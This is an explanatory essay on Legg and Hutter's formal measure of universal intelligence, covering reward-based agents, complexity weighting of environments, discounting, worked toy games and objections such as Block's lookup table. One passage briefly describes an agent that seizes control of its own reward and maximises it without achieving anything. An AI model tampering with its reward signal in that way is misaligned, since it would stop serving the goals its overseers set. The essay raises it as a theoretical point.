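# Universal intelligence: Legg and Hutter's formal measure and what it says about the space of possible agents

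## The problem, the formula and the ideas it uses

Universal intelligence is a mathematical measure that gives any agent, whether a person, an animal or a program, a single number for how well it does across a vast range of environments. An environment is anything an agent can act on and get results from, such as a board game, a maze or a stock market. The measure adds up the reward the agent can expect in every environment a computer could simulate, giving simpler environments more weight. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter gave the full account in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), where they offered the measure as a definition of intelligence for things that need not resemble human beings. Legg was then writing his doctorate under Hutter, and he later co-founded the AI company DeepMind.

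### Why IQ and the Turing test are not enough

Psychologists can compare two ten-year-olds with tests that give stable scores and predict school results fairly well. It is harder to compare a ten-year-old with a dog, a fly or a chess program, because they differ in senses, bodies, speed and surroundings. Separate tests for each, like those psychologists already use for children and adults, would not put the scores on a common scale. Testing a single ability doesn't work either. People once treated memory, arithmetic and chess as marks of intelligence, but any computer is trivially good at the first two, and fast machines can play chess largely by brute search. Animal researchers face similar difficulties. Rats learn some relationships much more easily by smell than by other senses, so a test that relies on sight may underrate them. Counting offspring instead of testing mental ability might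 rank bacteria as the most intelligent organisms.

The intelligence quotient (IQ) is the wrong kind of scale for measuring machine intelligence. Originally, a tester estimated a child's mental age, divided it by the child's real age and multiplied by 100, so a ten-year-old who performed like a typical twelve-year-old had an IQ of 120. Modern tests drop mental age and place a person on a bell curve centred on 100. Both versions measure a person's standing among other people. Among machines, one system may outperform another by many orders of magnitude, and the population changes all the time. An unaltered program would lose points whenever someone released a better one. Legg and Hutter wanted an absolute measure, which would not change when other systems improved.

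The questions in IQ tests are also a problem, because a programmer can write special routines for continuing number series and matching shapes. People's answers are informative because nobody is born with such routines. Legg and Hutter (2007), in the survey *Tests of Machine Intelligence*, pointed out that a program built this way might get a respectable IQ and be nearly useless for anything else. Most IQ tests are also static. They record which one-off problems a person can solve today, and measure the capacity to learn only indirectly, through what the person has already learned.

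Alan Turing's imitation game of 1950 avoids defining intelligence. Judges hold typed conversations with a hidden partner, and a machine that they cannot tell from a human counts as intelligent. The main problem with using the game as a general definition is that a machine could be intelligent and still fail, just as a dog has some intelligence but fails. To pass, a machine may have to fake slow arithmetic and typing mistakes, which makes the game a test of humanness. The result also depends on who is judging. One judge mistook a human for a machine because the judge thought no human could know that much about Shakespeare. These objections hold however well current machines do at the game.

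The philosopher Ned Block raised the opposite worry, that a machine could pass without being intelligent by looking up its replies in a gigantic table of stored answers. Legg and Hutter accept that this objection applies to any test of outward behaviour, including their own. They reply that they want a machine that succeeds in a huge variety of situations, and they do not care how it does so.

### The informal definition

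Legg and Hutter started from psychologists' own words. They gathered ten definitions of human intelligence, among them W. F. Dearborn's "capacity to learn or to profit by experience", and looked for common ground. In all of them an individual deals with something outside itself. Most imply success, and therefore a goal, though goals may differ from one person to the next. The stress on learning and adapting implies that the individual does not know in advance what it will face. Put together, this gives their working definition:

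"Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments."

The wording had barely changed since Legg and Hutter's first paper on the subject, *A Universal Measure of Intelligence for Artificial Agents* (2005), which referred to an agent's "general ability".

Legg and Hutter chose the ten definitions because they take a similar view, so the agreement among them is partly a result of the selection. It shows that the definition is respectable, but not that it is right. Definitions outside the ten are a better test. A statement signed by 52 experts describes intelligence through a list of capacities, including reasoning, planning, solving problems, thinking abstractly and learning quickly. Legg and Hutter answer that these are means to achieving goals. Someone who lacked one of them would achieve fewer goals in fewer environments, and a machine might succeed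 through capacities that no human has. Lewis Terman defined intelligence as the ability to carry on abstract thinking, which leaves "abstract thinking" to be defined.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil defined intelligence as the optimal use of limited resources, including time, to achieve goals, and several AI researchers have said similar things. Legg and Hutter leave such efficiency out of their definition. They argue that a rat with human powers of learning and problem-solving would not be more intelligent than a human merely because its brain was smaller. How quickly an agent learns from experience still affects its score, but the amount of computation behind each action does not. Two agents that act in the same way therefore get the same score, even if one uses far more computation.

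### Actions, observations and rewards

The definition refers to an agent, environments and goals, and each needs a mathematical counterpart. The environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, the agent responds with an action, and the cycle repeats. Suppose an agent can move left, right, up or down in a room. After each move it observes cold with a reward of 0, warm with a reward of 1, or hot with a reward of 0.3. These rewards make it the agent's goal to find the warm spot and stay there, even though nobody has told it to.

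The record of such an exchange is a history, written o₁r₁a₁o₂r₂a₂ and so on, with o for observations, r for rewards and a for actions. An agent, written π, is a rule that gives the probability of each next action for every history. An environment, written μ, is a rule that gives the probability of each next observation and reward, given the history so far. Neither definition refers to neurons, chips or software. This exchange is also the basis of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from rewards, and engineers use it under other names in control theory.

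Legg and Hutter use numerical rewards to give the agent a goal. The agent always tries to collect as much reward as it can, and the environment determines what earns it. An agent with no goal might be intelligent in some abstract sense, but nobody could observe its intelligence. Building a fixed goal into the agent would limit it to one task. Explaining the goal in words would work for people, but not for a cat or for most programs. Rewards don't require language, which is why animal trainers use treats. The drawback is that the agent has to discover what the task is while learning to do it, and a poor score does not show which of the two went wrong.

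### Occam's razor and the length of programs

That leaves the "wide range of environments". Because a computer could simulate infinitely many environments, they can't all be given equal weight. Legg and Hutter decide which should count for more by looking at how intelligent people choose between explanations.

A common test question gives the numbers 2, 4, 6, 8 and asks for the next one. Almost everyone answers 10, using the rule 2k, where k is the position in the series. But the rule 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits the four numbers, and its fifth value is 58. This polynomial equals 2k + 2(k − 1)(k − 2)(k − 3)(k − 4), and the second part is zero at the first four positions and 48 at the fifth. Replacing the 2 in front of the brackets with another number can make the fifth value anything without changing the first four, so the four numbers alone don't determine the next one. People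 choose 10 because they prefer the simplest explanation that fits, a principle known as Occam's razor, and test setters mark 10 as correct because they share that preference.

Following Occam's razor can lead to a bad result in a single case. Legg and Hutter imagine a questioner who lays twenty $10 notes on a table and asks "Yes or No?" for each one. The player wins the note by saying yes and loses it by saying no. By the thirteenth note, any sensible player is saying yes every time, but the thirteenth yes gets the player shot. A dim player who has missed the pattern might say no and live, but the sensible player still made the more intelligent choice given the information available. A measure of intelligence should therefore reward following the razor on average, by giving simple environments more weight. This makes a preference for simplicity part of the measure's definition of intelligence,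 so a critic who doubts the razor has reason to doubt the measure.

Legg and Hutter use the theory of computation to assign a number to simplicity. A Turing machine is an idealised computer with an endless tape, a head that reads and writes one symbol at a time, and a finite table of rules for what to write, where to move and what state to enter next. A universal Turing machine can imitate any other Turing machine. Given a description of another machine and that machine's input, it produces the same output that machine would. An ordinary computer would be universal if it had unlimited memory.

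Legg and Hutter fix one universal machine, the reference machine, and describe environments by programs for it, written as strings of 0s and 1s. The programs are prefix-free, meaning that no program is the beginning of another. If 10 is a program, then 101 and 1000 are not. The machine can therefore detect where a program ends without a special end mark. The same property keeps the total weight of all the environments from exceeding 1.

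The Kolmogorov complexity of an object, written K, is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it on the reference machine. A string of a trillion zeros has very low complexity, because a program for it needs only a loop, an instruction to print 0 and the number one trillion, which takes 40 binary digits. A record of a trillion coin flips, with 1 for heads and 0 for tails, almost certainly has no program much shorter than one that contains the whole record and prints it. This is because there are 2ⁿ strings of n bits but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs shorter than n − 10 bits, so fewer than one string in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than the string itself.

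An environment's complexity, K, is the length of the shortest program that computes its probabilities. An environment that flips a fair coin is simple because "heads with probability one half" is a short rule, even though a long record of its flips is complex.

### The formula

With these pieces Legg and Hutter can write the definition on one line:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the class E

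Υ, the Greek capital upsilon, is the universal intelligence of the agent π. The class E contains every environment whose probabilities a program can compute and whose rewards never add up to more than 1. The value V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in the environment μ, and it represents the "ability to achieve goals". The weight 2^(−K(μ)) halves with each extra bit in the environment's shortest program, so simpler environments count for more, in line with Occam's razor. Σ adds up the weighted values across the whole class to represent the "wide range".

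### Where the measure came from

The 2007 paper starts from psychology and works towards the formula, but the mathematics is older. Legg (2008), in his doctoral thesis *Machine Super Intelligence*, traces it to Ray Solomonoff, who studied the prediction of sequences of 0s and 1s in the 1960s. His method, now called Solomonoff induction, very rapidly learns to predict any sequence with a computable probability distribution, but its predictions do not affect what comes next. In the late 1990s Hutter added actions by combining Solomonoff's method with decision theory. The result was AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximises expected reward averaged over all computable environments, with more weight on simpler ones.

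Hutter's book *Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2004) also contains an "intelligence order relation", which ranks agents and puts AIXI at the top. Υ is a numerical variant of that relation. Legg explains the motive in his thesis. If AIXI really is an optimally intelligent machine, one might use the theory to measure the intelligence of everything else. AIXI's top score is not independent evidence for the measure, because Hutter constructed the ranking to reflect AIXI's own equations. Independent support has to come from the argument from psychologists' definitions.

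Legg and Hutter first sketched the measure in a two-page conference paper in 2005, which attracted some press. Legg explained in Fievet's magazine article *Measuring the intelligence of a machine* (2005) that he and Hutter wanted a wider concept of intelligence, of which human intelligence is one specific case. Legg and Hutter (2006) set out the formula and the main argument briefly in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, and their long paper followed in 2007 with a survey of rival tests and replies to critics.

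By then Legg and Hutter had heard two complaints at conferences more than any others. Some listeners said the work was obviously wrong because no equation could define intelligence, and would not explain further. Others said it was obviously right and merely restated reinforcement learning. Legg and Hutter concede much of the second complaint, since anyone who already accepts reinforcement learning as the most general picture of AI can reach Υ by adding Occam's razor and a little complexity theory. But not everyone accepts that picture, so they spend many pages on what psychologists mean by "intelligence".

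The University of Lugano accepted Legg's thesis, which has a chapter on the measure, in June 2008. *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, Quarel and Catt, 2024), a 500-page textbook for advanced undergraduates, covers the wider theory, including twenty years of further results and some practical approximations to AIXI.

Three questions about the formula remain. Does it rank agents sensibly, with flexible learners above narrow specialists? Can anyone compute or approximate the score? And does such a broad definition show that human-like minds are rare among all possible intelligent agents?

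## How an agent is scored in a single environment

The value V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent π can expect in the environment μ. Calculating it requires the probabilities that define the agent and the environment, and a decision about how much later rewards should count.

### Histories and probabilities

In Legg and Hutter's setup, the set of actions is finite and each reward lies between 0 and 1. The agent acts at the end of each cycle, so the reward in cycle k can depend on earlier actions but not on the action in cycle k.

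The agent and the environment are both conditional probabilities. π(a₂ | o₁r₁a₁o₂r₂) is the probability that the agent takes the action a₂ in the second cycle, given the history o₁r₁a₁o₂r₂. In the same way, μ(o₂r₂ | o₁r₁a₁) is the probability that the environment responds to the first action with the observation o₂ and the reward r₂. Multiplying these along a history gives the probability of the whole history:

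P(o₁r₁a₁o₂r₂) = μ(o₁r₁) × π(a₁ | o₁r₁) × μ(o₂r₂ | o₁r₁a₁)

The expected reward in the second cycle is the average of r₂ over all such histories, weighted by probability. Later cycles work the same way with longer histories.

The definition puts almost no limits on the agent. It may choose its actions randomly or deterministically, it may use everything that has happened since the first cycle, and it need not be computable. A person pressing keys would qualify, and so would a program that ignores its inputs and prints the digits of the square root of e.

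Legg and Hutter illustrate the model with a game of two coins. In each cycle the player guesses how many of two tossed 50-cent coins will land heads, and keeps both coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, two of the four equally likely outcomes have exactly one head, so guessing 1 wins half the time and guessing 0 or 2 wins a quarter of the time. If each coin instead lands heads with probability h, guessing 2 wins with probability h² and guessing 1 with probability 2h(1 − h), so 2 becomes the better guess once h exceeds two thirds. At h = 0.8, guessing 2 wins 64% of the time and guessing 1 wins 32%. A player who keeps count of past tosses can discover this and switch to 2, unlike a player who always guesses 1.

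Because the game never ends, an agent that always guesses 1 can expect infinite total winnings. So can an agent that always guesses 0, although with fair coins it wins only half as often. Comparing the two requires a way of counting rewards that keeps the totals finite.

### Early rewards and late rewards

Any such method has to specify how early and late rewards are weighted, because which agent is better can depend on how long one is willing to wait. Legg and Hutter compare an agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 in every cycle with one that explores for 80 cycles, averaging 0.2, and then earns 1.0 in every cycle. After 100 cycles the quick agent has about 90 and the explorer has 36. The explorer catches up at cycle 640, and after 1,000 cycles it leads by 936 to 900.

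The usual solution in reinforcement learning is geometric discounting, which multiplies the reward in cycle i by γⁱ, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. The value is then

V = (1/Γ) × the expected sum of γⁱrᵢ over all cycles i

where Γ is the sum of all the weights γⁱ, so that V is a weighted average of the rewards. With γ = 0.95, a reward of 0.7 ten cycles ahead counts as 0.42, and the same reward a hundred cycles ahead counts as about 0.004. The quick agent then has a value of 0.9 and the explorer only 0.21. With γ = 0.999 the explorer wins with 0.94, so the choice of γ decides the ranking.

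Legg and Hutter say that an agent using geometric discounting has an effective horizon of 1/(1 − γ) cycles, which is 20 for γ = 0.95. Rewards far beyond the horizon hardly affect its choices. Hutter's *General Discounting versus Average Reward* (2006) instead defines the horizon as the number of upcoming cycles that hold half of the remaining discount weight, which gives 14. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) does not fix the fraction. If it is 99%, the horizon is 90 cycles. Under all of these definitions, the horizon is the same in cycle 1,000 as in cycle 1.

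A fixed horizon is a serious flaw in a universal measure, because for every horizon there is some task that needs a longer one. Looking five moves ahead is enough for noughts and crosses but not for chess. Raising γ lengthens the horizon but doesn't remove it. γ is also a free parameter, so each value would give a different measure of intelligence, and Legg and Hutter wanted a single one.

Quadratic discounting removes the parameter by giving the reward in cycle i the weight 1/i². The horizon then grows with the agent's age. This is easiest to see with the nearly identical weights 1/(i(i + 1)), which add up to 1/k from cycle k onwards and to 1/(2k) from cycle 2k onwards. An agent in cycle k therefore has half of its remaining weight in the next k cycles. Legg and Hutter find this appealing because people aged k years seldom plan more than about k years ahead.

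Each of these weights is tied to a particular cycle number. If the weights depended instead on how far away a reward was, the agent might keep changing its plans. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) analyses this problem in general. In an example from Hutter's 2006 paper, an agent can press a button once, in any cycle it likes, and pressing it in cycle k gives a reward of (k − 1)/k, which is 0 in the first cycle, 1/2 in the second and 2/3 in the third. An agent that always looks two cycles ahead sees that pressing in the next cycle would give a larger reward than pressing now, so it waits. It makes the same comparison in every cycle, so it never presses the button and gets no reward.

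### A limit on the total reward

In the end Legg and Hutter chose neither kind of discounting. Discounting does two jobs, keeping the sum finite and setting the balance between early and late rewards, and they found a simpler way to do both. They admit only environments whose rewards can never add up to more than 1. The value is then just the expected total:

V(π, μ) = the expected sum of r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + ..., which is at most 1

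Each environment's rewards determine how much it matters to act early, so there is no common horizon or discount factor γ to choose. Some environments give most of their reward in the first few cycles, while others give none until cycle 10,000.

The coin game pays a dollar for every correct guess, so its total reward can exceed the limit. A version that pays 2^(−k) for a correct guess in cycle k stays within it, and so does one that pays a thousandth of a dollar for each of the first thousand correct guesses and then stops. The class includes both, along with infinitely many others that spread the same reward differently over time. Legg and Hutter's measure therefore still contains a time preference, but it is set by the weights in the final sum, where versions with shorter programs count for more. This improves on picking γ by hand, because the rule that weights the environments also sets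 the balance between early and late rewards.

The limit has two drawbacks. No general procedure can check whether a program satisfies it, and some environments that meet it have no best policy. In Hutter's button game, for example, pressing the button in cycle k gives a single reward of (k − 1)/k, which is always less than 1 and so within the limit. An agent that presses in cycle 100 gets 0.99, and one that presses in cycle 1,000 gets 0.999. However long an agent waits, another can do better by waiting longer, but an agent that waits forever gets nothing. Discounting gives the game a best time to press, which is the fifth cycle with γ = 0.95 and the second with quadratic weights.

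Later work has often restored discounting. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2015) explicitly includes γ in the value to make clear that the sum is finite. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) uses a general discount function. With finitely many actions and perceptions, this guarantees that every environment the paper considers has a best policy. Its theorems are therefore about a measure closely related to the 2007 one, and applying them to the original takes some care.

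### Two games worked out

Legg and Hutter describe two small games whose values can be worked out exactly. Each offers two actions and no observations apart from the reward, and both satisfy the limit.

In the alternation game, the actions are up and down. The reward in cycle k is 2^(−k) if the agent's last two actions were different, and 0 if they were the same. The agent hasn't taken two actions until the start of cycle 3, so the first possible reward is 1/8. An agent that alternates from the start earns 1/8 + 1/16 + 1/32 + ..., which totals 1/4. An agent that chooses at random switches actions half the time, so its expected total is 1/8. An agent that repeats one action forever gets 0.

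In the slide game, an agent at the bottom of a playground slide can rest or climb. Climbing gives no reward, but in the next cycle the agent slides down whatever it does. Resting gives a reward of 2^(−k−4) and sliding gives 2^(−k), where k is the cycle in which the reward arrives.

An agent that always rests gets its first reward, 1/64, in cycle 2. The rewards then halve every cycle, for a total of 1/32. An agent that always climbs gets 0 in cycle 2, 1/8 for the slide in cycle 3, 0 in cycle 4, and 1/32 for the slide in cycle 5. Each slide's reward is a quarter of the previous one, so the total is (1/8)/(1 − 1/4) = 1/6.

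Random play takes a little algebra. All payments halve from one cycle to the next, so whenever the agent is at the bottom it faces the same game on a smaller scale. Suppose the agent is at the bottom and the reward for its next choice arrives in cycle k. Write its expected reward from then on as w × 2^(−k). Half the time it rests, collects 2^(−k)/16 and faces the same game one cycle later, when everything is worth half as much. The other half of the time it climbs, collects 2^(−k)/2 for the slide and faces the same game two cycles later, when everything is worth a quarter as much. Dividing through by 2^(−k) gives

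w = ½(1/16 + w/2) + ½(1/2 + w/4)

and so w = 9/20. The first choice pays off in cycle 2, so the value of random play is 9/20 × 1/4 = 9/80.

| Game | Policy | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Alternation | always alternate | 1/4 = 0.25 |
| Alternation | choose at random | 1/8 = 0.125 |
| Alternation | repeat one action | 0 |
| Slide | always climb | 1/6 ≈ 0.167 |
| Slide | choose at random | 9/80 ≈ 0.113 |
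| Slide | always rest | 1/32 ≈ 0.031 |

An agent that cares only about its next reward will always rest, because resting gives an immediate reward and climbing doesn't. It earns less than a third as much as an agent that acts at random. Looking one cycle further ahead would correct this mistake, because climbing and then sliding earns more than five times as much over two cycles as resting twice.

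The short-sighted agent would score higher if it occasionally climbed by mistake. If it climbs with probability p each time it is at the bottom, the same algebra gives a value of (1 + 7p)/(16(2 + p)), which rises with p. An agent that climbs one time in twenty gets about 0.041, still far below random play. An agent with a consistently bad habit can therefore score lower than one that acts at random.

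These games are a poor test of learning. In the alternation game, half of all the reward arrives in cycle 3, before the agent has had any chance to learn which actions are rewarded. Less than a thousandth of the total arrives after cycle 10, so an agent that needed ten cycles to discover the pattern and then played perfectly would gain almost nothing from its discovery. An environment that spreads its reward over a thousand cycles tests learning much better, and the class includes many of those.

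V measures the reward an agent is expected to collect, not the fraction of the available reward. Perfect play scores 1/4 in the alternation game and 1/6 on the slide, and Legg and Hutter do not rescale either value to 1. An environment that offers little reward therefore has little effect on an agent's overall score, however well the agent plays.

### Whose reward is it?

In all these examples the reward comes from the environment. That is natural for a game, but the physical universe doesn't give rewards to particular agents, as Legg and Hutter themselves object. Strictly speaking, a reward is an interpretation of the state of the world, and in people the interpretation happens inside. For example, the pain of touching something hot comes from the person's own nervous system. Perhaps the reward should then be part of the agent.

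Moving the reward inside the agent would break the measure. An agent with complete control over its rewards could give itself the maximum in every cycle and do nothing else, which Legg and Hutter compare to taking drugs. Hibbard gives a related reason for keeping the reward outside. If agents set their own standards of success, those with lenient standards would score higher, and an agent that counted every outcome as a success would get a top score without achieving anything.

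Legg and Hutter reply that a more accurate model would have three parts: an agent, an environment and a separate goal system that rewards the agent according to the state of the environment. The limit on total reward would then apply to the goal system, so we would not have to assume that the universe obeys it. But they say that treating the goal system as part of the environment is enough for defining intelligence.

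This works mathematically. If one program simulates a world and another awards points for what happens in it, together they form a single program that outputs observations and rewards. The agent receives the same observations and rewards either way, so its score is the same. Separating the goal system would make the model easier to interpret but would not change any of the values worked out above.

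The reply is less convincing for an agent that already has goals of its own. A cat may understand how to earn a treat and not want it. This cat scores no better than one that never worked out the trick, because V counts only the reward collected. Leike and Hutter consider the extreme case of an agent that tries to get as little reward as possible. In their discounted version, where each reward lies between 0 and 1, replacing every reward r with 1 − r turns a reward minimiser into a reward maximiser. Getting a very low score is therefore as hard as getting a very high one, and the lowest-scoring agent is as capable as the highest-scoring one.

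V therefore depends on both an agent's ability to achieve goals and its readiness to pursue whatever goal the reward defines. This is not a problem for programs built to maximise reward. But an animal, a person, or a machine with some other goal may score low only because it was not trying to maximise reward.

The model also assumes that the agent and the environment affect each other only through actions, observations and rewards. A real machine is part of the world it acts on, and that world could damage or alter it. Some later definitions take this into account.

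### Look-up tables and the Chinese room

V depends only on what an agent does, so Block's machine, which looks up its answers in a gigantic table, could score well. Legg and Hutter accept this because they care whether a machine succeeds, not how it does so.

Leike and Hutter later showed that such a table can score as close as one likes to any agent, including the best possible one. The table stores what the agent would do in the first k cycles after every possible history, then repeats some arbitrary action. Both collect the same expected reward for the first k cycles, so their scores differ by at most the share of weight that discounting leaves for later cycles, which shrinks toward zero as k grows. With γ = 0.95, storing 90 cycles brings the table within 0.01 of the original agent on a scale from 0 to 1.

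That proof relies on discounting, but a similar argument works for the 2007 version. Its rewards are never negative and never add up to more than 1, so for any agent the expected reward after cycle k shrinks towards zero as k grows. A table that copies the agent for long enough therefore scores almost as well, or better.

Nobody could build a machine that looks up every action in a table. Even if the environment had only four possible perceptions, a table covering 90 cycles would need more than 10⁵⁴ entries, and someone would have to work out the right action for each. But Block's objection requires only that such a machine be logically possible, and he is right that it is.

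For this reason, some researchers have wanted to examine how a machine works internally. Ricardo Gudwin argued that testing a system as a black box is not enough and that its architecture should also count. David Dowe proposed adding to the Turing test a requirement that the machine hold its knowledge in compressed form, which would rule out a lookup table. Legg and Hutter could have added a similar condition, but it would have excluded some machines for how they succeed, even if they succeed everywhere. Their informal definition refers only to achieving goals.

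Legg and Hutter's reply to Block is good if the aim is to measure what a machine can do. A complete table would respond sensibly to every possible course of events, including its own early mistakes, so from the outside it would learn and adapt as well as the agent it copied. But many people use "intelligent" partly to describe how someone arrives at an answer, and they would credit the intelligence to whoever compiled the table. Υ doesn't capture that part of the ordinary meaning, which Legg and Hutter gave up deliberately.

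The philosopher John Searle raises a similar challenge about understanding. He imagines himself in a room, following written rules for manipulating Chinese characters. His answers make sense to Chinese speakers outside, but he doesn't understand a word. He argues that a machine running a program may likewise appear intelligent and understand nothing.

Legg and Hutter answer that if the room performs exactly as well as someone who understands Chinese, the missing understanding makes no practical difference, and they are not sure how to define it. If understanding does improve performance in some well-defined situation, they argue, then Υ already measures it in part, because Υ covers performance in all such situations. They say the same about consciousness, emotion and creativity. Creativity, suitably defined, probably helps an agent adapt to difficult environments, and to that extent it raises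 the score.

This shows that the measure needs no separate term for understanding, but it doesn't answer Searle's argument. He grants that the room behaves perfectly and denies that anything in it understands, so a measure of behaviour can't refute him. The claim that Υ measures understanding "in part" is also weaker than it sounds. If understanding helped only in very complicated environments, such as conversations in Chinese, an agent without any understanding would score almost as well as one with it, because those environments have tiny weights.

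## How the environments are weighted and added up

An agent's universal intelligence, Υ, depends on which environments belong to the class E and how much each one counts.

### Why the environments must be computable

Legg and Hutter include only environments in which a program can compute the probabilities of observations and rewards. Allowing every rule that gives such probabilities would create two problems. There are uncountably many such rules but only countably many finite descriptions, so nobody could write most of them down, let alone test an agent in them on a computer. Most would also have too little structure for an agent to learn anything. There are still infinitely many computable environments, with no upper limit on their complexity.

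Some critics object that the physical universe may not be computable, for example because they think free will rules it out. Legg and Hutter reply that standard physics contains no law that is incomputable in the relevant sense, and that no experiment shows there must be one. Chaotic and quantum systems can be extremely hard to simulate, but a Turing machine could do it given enough time. A quantum computer may be faster, but it can't compute anything that a Turing machine can't. If physicists discovered an incomputable process, it would probably lead to a new model of computation, which could be used to define a new version of the measure. Even without a new version, a computable approximation of the universe would still be very accurate in a huge range of situations, so an agent that did well in computable environments would most likely do well in ours.

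If physics turns out to be incomputable, only the last of these replies supports keeping the current measure. Replacing the model of computation would change the definition, and Legg and Hutter wanted a definition that new discoveries were unlikely to change.

One can also object that the class is too large. Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, cites the physicist Seth Lloyd's estimate that the universe holds at most 10⁹⁰ bits. On that estimate only finitely many environments could ever exist, and Hibbard prefers a measure that uses a finite number. Alexander (2019), in *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, defends the infinite class by comparing it to the Turing machine, which has an endless tape although no real computer does. He argues that without such simplifications, computer science would be full of arbitrary decisions about how much memory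 an ideal computer has. He also imagines a chess champion aboard the sinking Titanic, who will almost certainly never play again, and still counts the ability to play as part of the champion's intelligence. This is a good reason to include environments that an agent will never meet, though it doesn't determine how much they should count.

### Environments that may end

Legg and Hutter number the computable environments μ₁, μ₂, μ₃ and so on, and define the complexity of each as the complexity of its number. This requires a program that can produce the list, but no such program exists.

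To see why, suppose there were one. Then we could build a computable environment missing from its list. The new environment always gives a reward of 0 and sends one of two observations in each cycle, whatever the agent does. In cycle n it takes the nth environment on the list and estimates how likely that environment would be to produce the observations sent so far followed by each of the two options, if the agent always took the same action. The two probabilities add up to at most 1, so at least one of them is no more than a half. The new environment sends the observation with the lower estimate. It produces the resulting sequence with certainty, while the nth environment on the list would produce it with a probability of at most about a half. The new environment therefore differs from every environment on the list, even though it is computable and never exceeds the limit on total reward.

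Faulty programs are hard to recognise. For example, a program might flip a coin and send "warm" if it lands heads. If it lands tails, the program runs a second program and sends "cold" if that one stops. If the second program runs forever, "warm" has a probability of one half and "cold" has a probability of 0, so the probabilities add up to one half instead of 1. Turing proved that no general method can determine whether a program will stop, so no general method can determine whether a program is faulty in this way.

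Later work solves the problem by admitting the faulty programs too. Leike and Hutter use a larger class, the lower semicomputable semimeasures. In a semimeasure, the probabilities of the possible next perceptions may add up to less than 1. "Lower semicomputable" means that a program can approach each probability from below, with estimates that never fall, but without ever showing how close they are. In the coin example, the estimate for "cold" stays at 0 while the second program runs, and rises to one half if that program stops. A program can list all of these environments because it no longer has to check whether any of them gets stuck. The 2007 class is a subclass of this one, apart from the different treatment of discounting.

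Leike and Hutter suggest that the missing probability might mean that the environment ends or the agent dies, but they consider semimeasures mainly a technical trick and say that "nothing hinges on the interpretation". *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) treats it as the probability that no further observation arrives. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Wyeth and Hutter call death the mainstream interpretation but know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match a real chance of dying. They propose that it may instead represent ignorance, because a program that gets stuck has stopped making predictions and anything might happen next. On this reading, the semimeasure represents a set of ordinary probability distributions, each of which assigns the missing probability in a different way. Wyeth and Hutter study a cautious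 rule that values a policy by the worst distribution in the set.

An example of theirs shows what is at stake. In each cycle the agent chooses 1 or 2 and gets that number as its reward, but choosing 2 has a 50% chance of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. The reward in cycle k is multiplied by 2^(−k). An agent that always chooses 1 has a value of 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ..., which is 1. For an agent that always chooses 2, the value depends on the interpretation:

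| How the missing probability is treated | Value of always choosing 2 |
|---|---|
| The agent dies and gets nothing more | 2/3 |
| The worst possible rewards follow, which here means 1 in every cycle | 4/3 |
| The remaining probabilities are scaled up to add to 1 | 2 |

Always choosing 2 is therefore worse than always choosing 1 if the agent dies, but better under the other two interpretations.

The first two disagree only because the smallest reward in this example is 1. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the two give the same value whenever 0 is a possible reward and no reward is negative, since the worst that can then follow is no further reward. This supports Leike and Hutter's remark for the usual kind of reward. The proof does not cover scaling up the probabilities, which would give different scores even when 0 is a possible reward. Wyeth and Hutter also cite Martin, Everitt and Hutter's earlier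 finding that agents with only negative rewards become suicidal, because death stops the losses.

### Why equal weights fail

The values can't be combined in the simplest way, by giving every environment the same weight, because there are infinitely many environments and the weights can total only 1. If each weight were one in a million, the first million environments would use up that total. Any other positive weight would also use it up after a finite number of environments, and a weight of zero would give every agent a score of zero.

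A finite set does allow equal weights, but Hibbard proved that they can make the measure useless. His result holds under these conditions:

- There are finitely many actions, observations and rewards.
- Every environment is a deterministic finite state machine. It has n states, and its current state and the agent's action determine the next state, the observation and the reward. The number n lies between a lower limit L and an upper limit H.
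- All machines with the same number of states have equal weight. Different sizes may have different total weights, which add up to 1.
- In a machine with n states, only the first M(n) cycles count, where M(n) is at most n. The weights of the rewards in those cycles add up to 1.
- No machine can ever return to a state it has left, and every path from the start to a final state lasts at least M(n) cycles. Hibbard calls this the No Repeating State Condition.

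Under these conditions every agent gets the same score, the average of the possible rewards. If the rewards are 0 and 1, an agent that learns brilliantly and one that acts at random both score one half.

The smallest interesting case has two states, one observation, two actions (up and down) and rewards of 0 and 1. The machine starts in the first state, moves to the second and stops. Each machine is defined by four rewards, one for each action in each state, so there are 16 machines. Up earns 1 in the first state in eight of them. In the second state, up and down each earn 1 in four of those eight, so the agent can't use the first reward to predict the second.

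Hibbard's proof extends this to all the machines in his class. He pairs machines that are identical except for the reward for one action in one state. The agent can't tell the two apart before it reaches that state, so it is equally likely to take that action in both. It never returns to the state, so it can't use what it learned there. Every possible reward is therefore equally common at every step across all the machines.

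The condition against repeating states is essential, because when states repeat, an agent can benefit from learning even if all machines have equal weight. Suppose each machine has only one state. There are then four ways to assign rewards of 0 and 1 to two actions. One machine rewards both actions, one rewards neither, and two reward only one. Random play averages one half across the four machines. An agent that tries both actions and keeps to the better one approaches an average of three quarters, because it soon gets the full reward every time in three of them.

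Hibbard argues that his condition is realistic because, by the second law of thermodynamics, the universe never returns to exactly the same state. But he also points out that people learn from situations that are similar without being identical. If all the machines count equally, similarity doesn't help an agent predict results, because a machine in which similar situations have similar results counts no more than one in which they don't. He concludes that a useful measure must give more weight to environments whose past helps an agent predict their future.

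### Halving the weight with every bit

Legg and Hutter's weight has the form 2^(−K(μ)) because each bit has two possible values. If someone wrote a program by tossing a coin for each bit, the probability of getting a particular 10-bit program would be 2⁻¹⁰, and each extra bit would halve it.

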